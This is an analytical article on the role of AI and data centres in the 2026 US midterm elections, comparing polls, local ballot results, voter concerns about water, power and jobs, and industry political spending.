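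Local ballots were even more one-sided. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Mills (2026) counts 41 contests on data centres and finds that opponents of development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 in favour of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of data centres and other projects. Such contests tend to happen where people are already arguing about a data centre, so the results are weak evidence of how people would vote elsewhere.

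In CNN's exit poll, 57% of voters thought AI would mostly hurt society, and 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote. So at least 34% expected AI to do harm but didn't consider it crucial to their vote. When asked which party they trusted to deal with AI, 43% said neither, similar to the four in ten in the Associated Press and NORC poll.

AI appears far more or far less important in other polls. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said in a webinar reported by Mills that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, with 1%. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% named AI as the country's biggest issue and another 3% named it as the second biggest.

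| Source | What voters could answer | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, in Mills | What drove their vote | 1% |
| Puck | The two biggest issues facing the country | 4% |
| CNN | Whether AI and data centres were crucial to their vote | 23% |
| CBS News | Whether data centres were a major factor | Over half |

These results are compatible because voters can call many issues a major factor. Roughly nine in ten said that about government corruption, according to CBS News (2026). When voters have to choose one issue, many choose the economy or the cost of living, and almost none choose AI. Questions that limit the choice measure salience better, and the CNN figure is probably closer to the level of concern a campaign could use.

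In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. In late September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. This preference applies to candidates who are otherwise alike, whereas real candidates differ in many other ways.

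### Were voters afraid of a takeover?

Most of the anger about data centres concerned water, electricity, noise and jobs. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed construction in their community, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. When opponents explained why in their own words, the environment came up in 28% of the explanations, quality of life in 15% and the cost of utilities in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, the only category that could include fear of a takeover. One person in this group wanted AI "proven safe" before companies used it on a massive scale.

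Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) similarly lists electricity rates, water use and jobs as the main concerns in both parties.

Many of Trump's most loyal supporters seem to favour AI development but not data centres near their homes. In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% wanted a pause. Only 29% would support a data centre within ten miles of their home, while 40% would oppose one.

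The subjects overlap, though. CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good oppose data centres in their community, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the same webinar as Buchanan that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centres, but he warned against dismissing their complaints about water and bills as irrational. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance.

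According to Mills, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said the voters he heard from felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about any one thing AI did. This feeling is closer to worry about a slow handover of decisions to AI than to fear of a machine revolt, but prices or social media could cause it too.

The risk of human extinction did come up in the campaign. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said that the "titans of Silicon Valley" dig bunkers for themselves while warning that their AI could wipe out humanity. He used the danger to criticize the rich, and many voters may first hear about it this way. But resentment of billionaires also had limits. Curi reports that a proposed wealth tax on them in California was heading for defeat the next morning.

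### Did AI change the result?

In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democrats for the House by 48% to 25%. Part of that lead exists because 76% of Democrats opposed data centres, compared with 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. If the three groups were the same size, 39% of opponents would be Democrats and 27% Republicans, even if data centres had changed no votes.

Opposition to data centres was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This makes it more plausible that the opposition increased that support, but something else could explain the link. Trump had loudly championed data centres, and told Americans who preferred "squalor" to do without them. Someone who had turned against Trump over prices might have turned against data centres as well, and would have voted Democratic anyway.

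Voters had many reasons to turn against Trump. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on him, driven by the economy, and reports that most voters were also critical of his tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. Most Republicans who opposed a data centre in their area still voted Republican. The National Memo's *Poll* (2026) reports that only about 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024, and notes that some people misremember how they voted. Exit polls also exclude people who did not vote.

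AI could still have decided a very close race. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district and AI is the main issue for 1% of them. If those 3,000 voters split 70 to 30, one candidate gains a net 1,200 votes, or 0.4% of the total. To find out whether this happened, researchers would have to compare districts that saw the ads about AI with similar districts that didn't.

Politicians can act before that evidence arrives, because they respond to what they think voters will do. Before the election, Hochul approved what the Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* calls the first state moratorium on AI data centres. Abbott and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, became more sceptical of data centres as polling day approached, according to Mamo, who admitted that he had not seen their private polls. Data centres are the most plausible case so far of opinion changing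 policy. This fits the research on salience, because a data centre is easy to see, affects a particular town and has neighbours who will vote on that one issue.

The industry has tried to shape opinion and elections in turn. Leading the Future, a political network backed by Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in support in August 2025 and helped candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

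Local anger could also slow AI development, which the open letters never did. Curi reports that Texas accounts for 41% of the new American data centre capacity expected in 2028, and that nearly two-thirds of the national total could face delays, though most analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently. A moratorium on construction doesn't require any company to test its models or control them better. It could give researchers more time to work on alignment, or it could persuade companies to build in countries where American voters have no say. A few days after the election, Trump threatened to penalise companies that move construction abroad.
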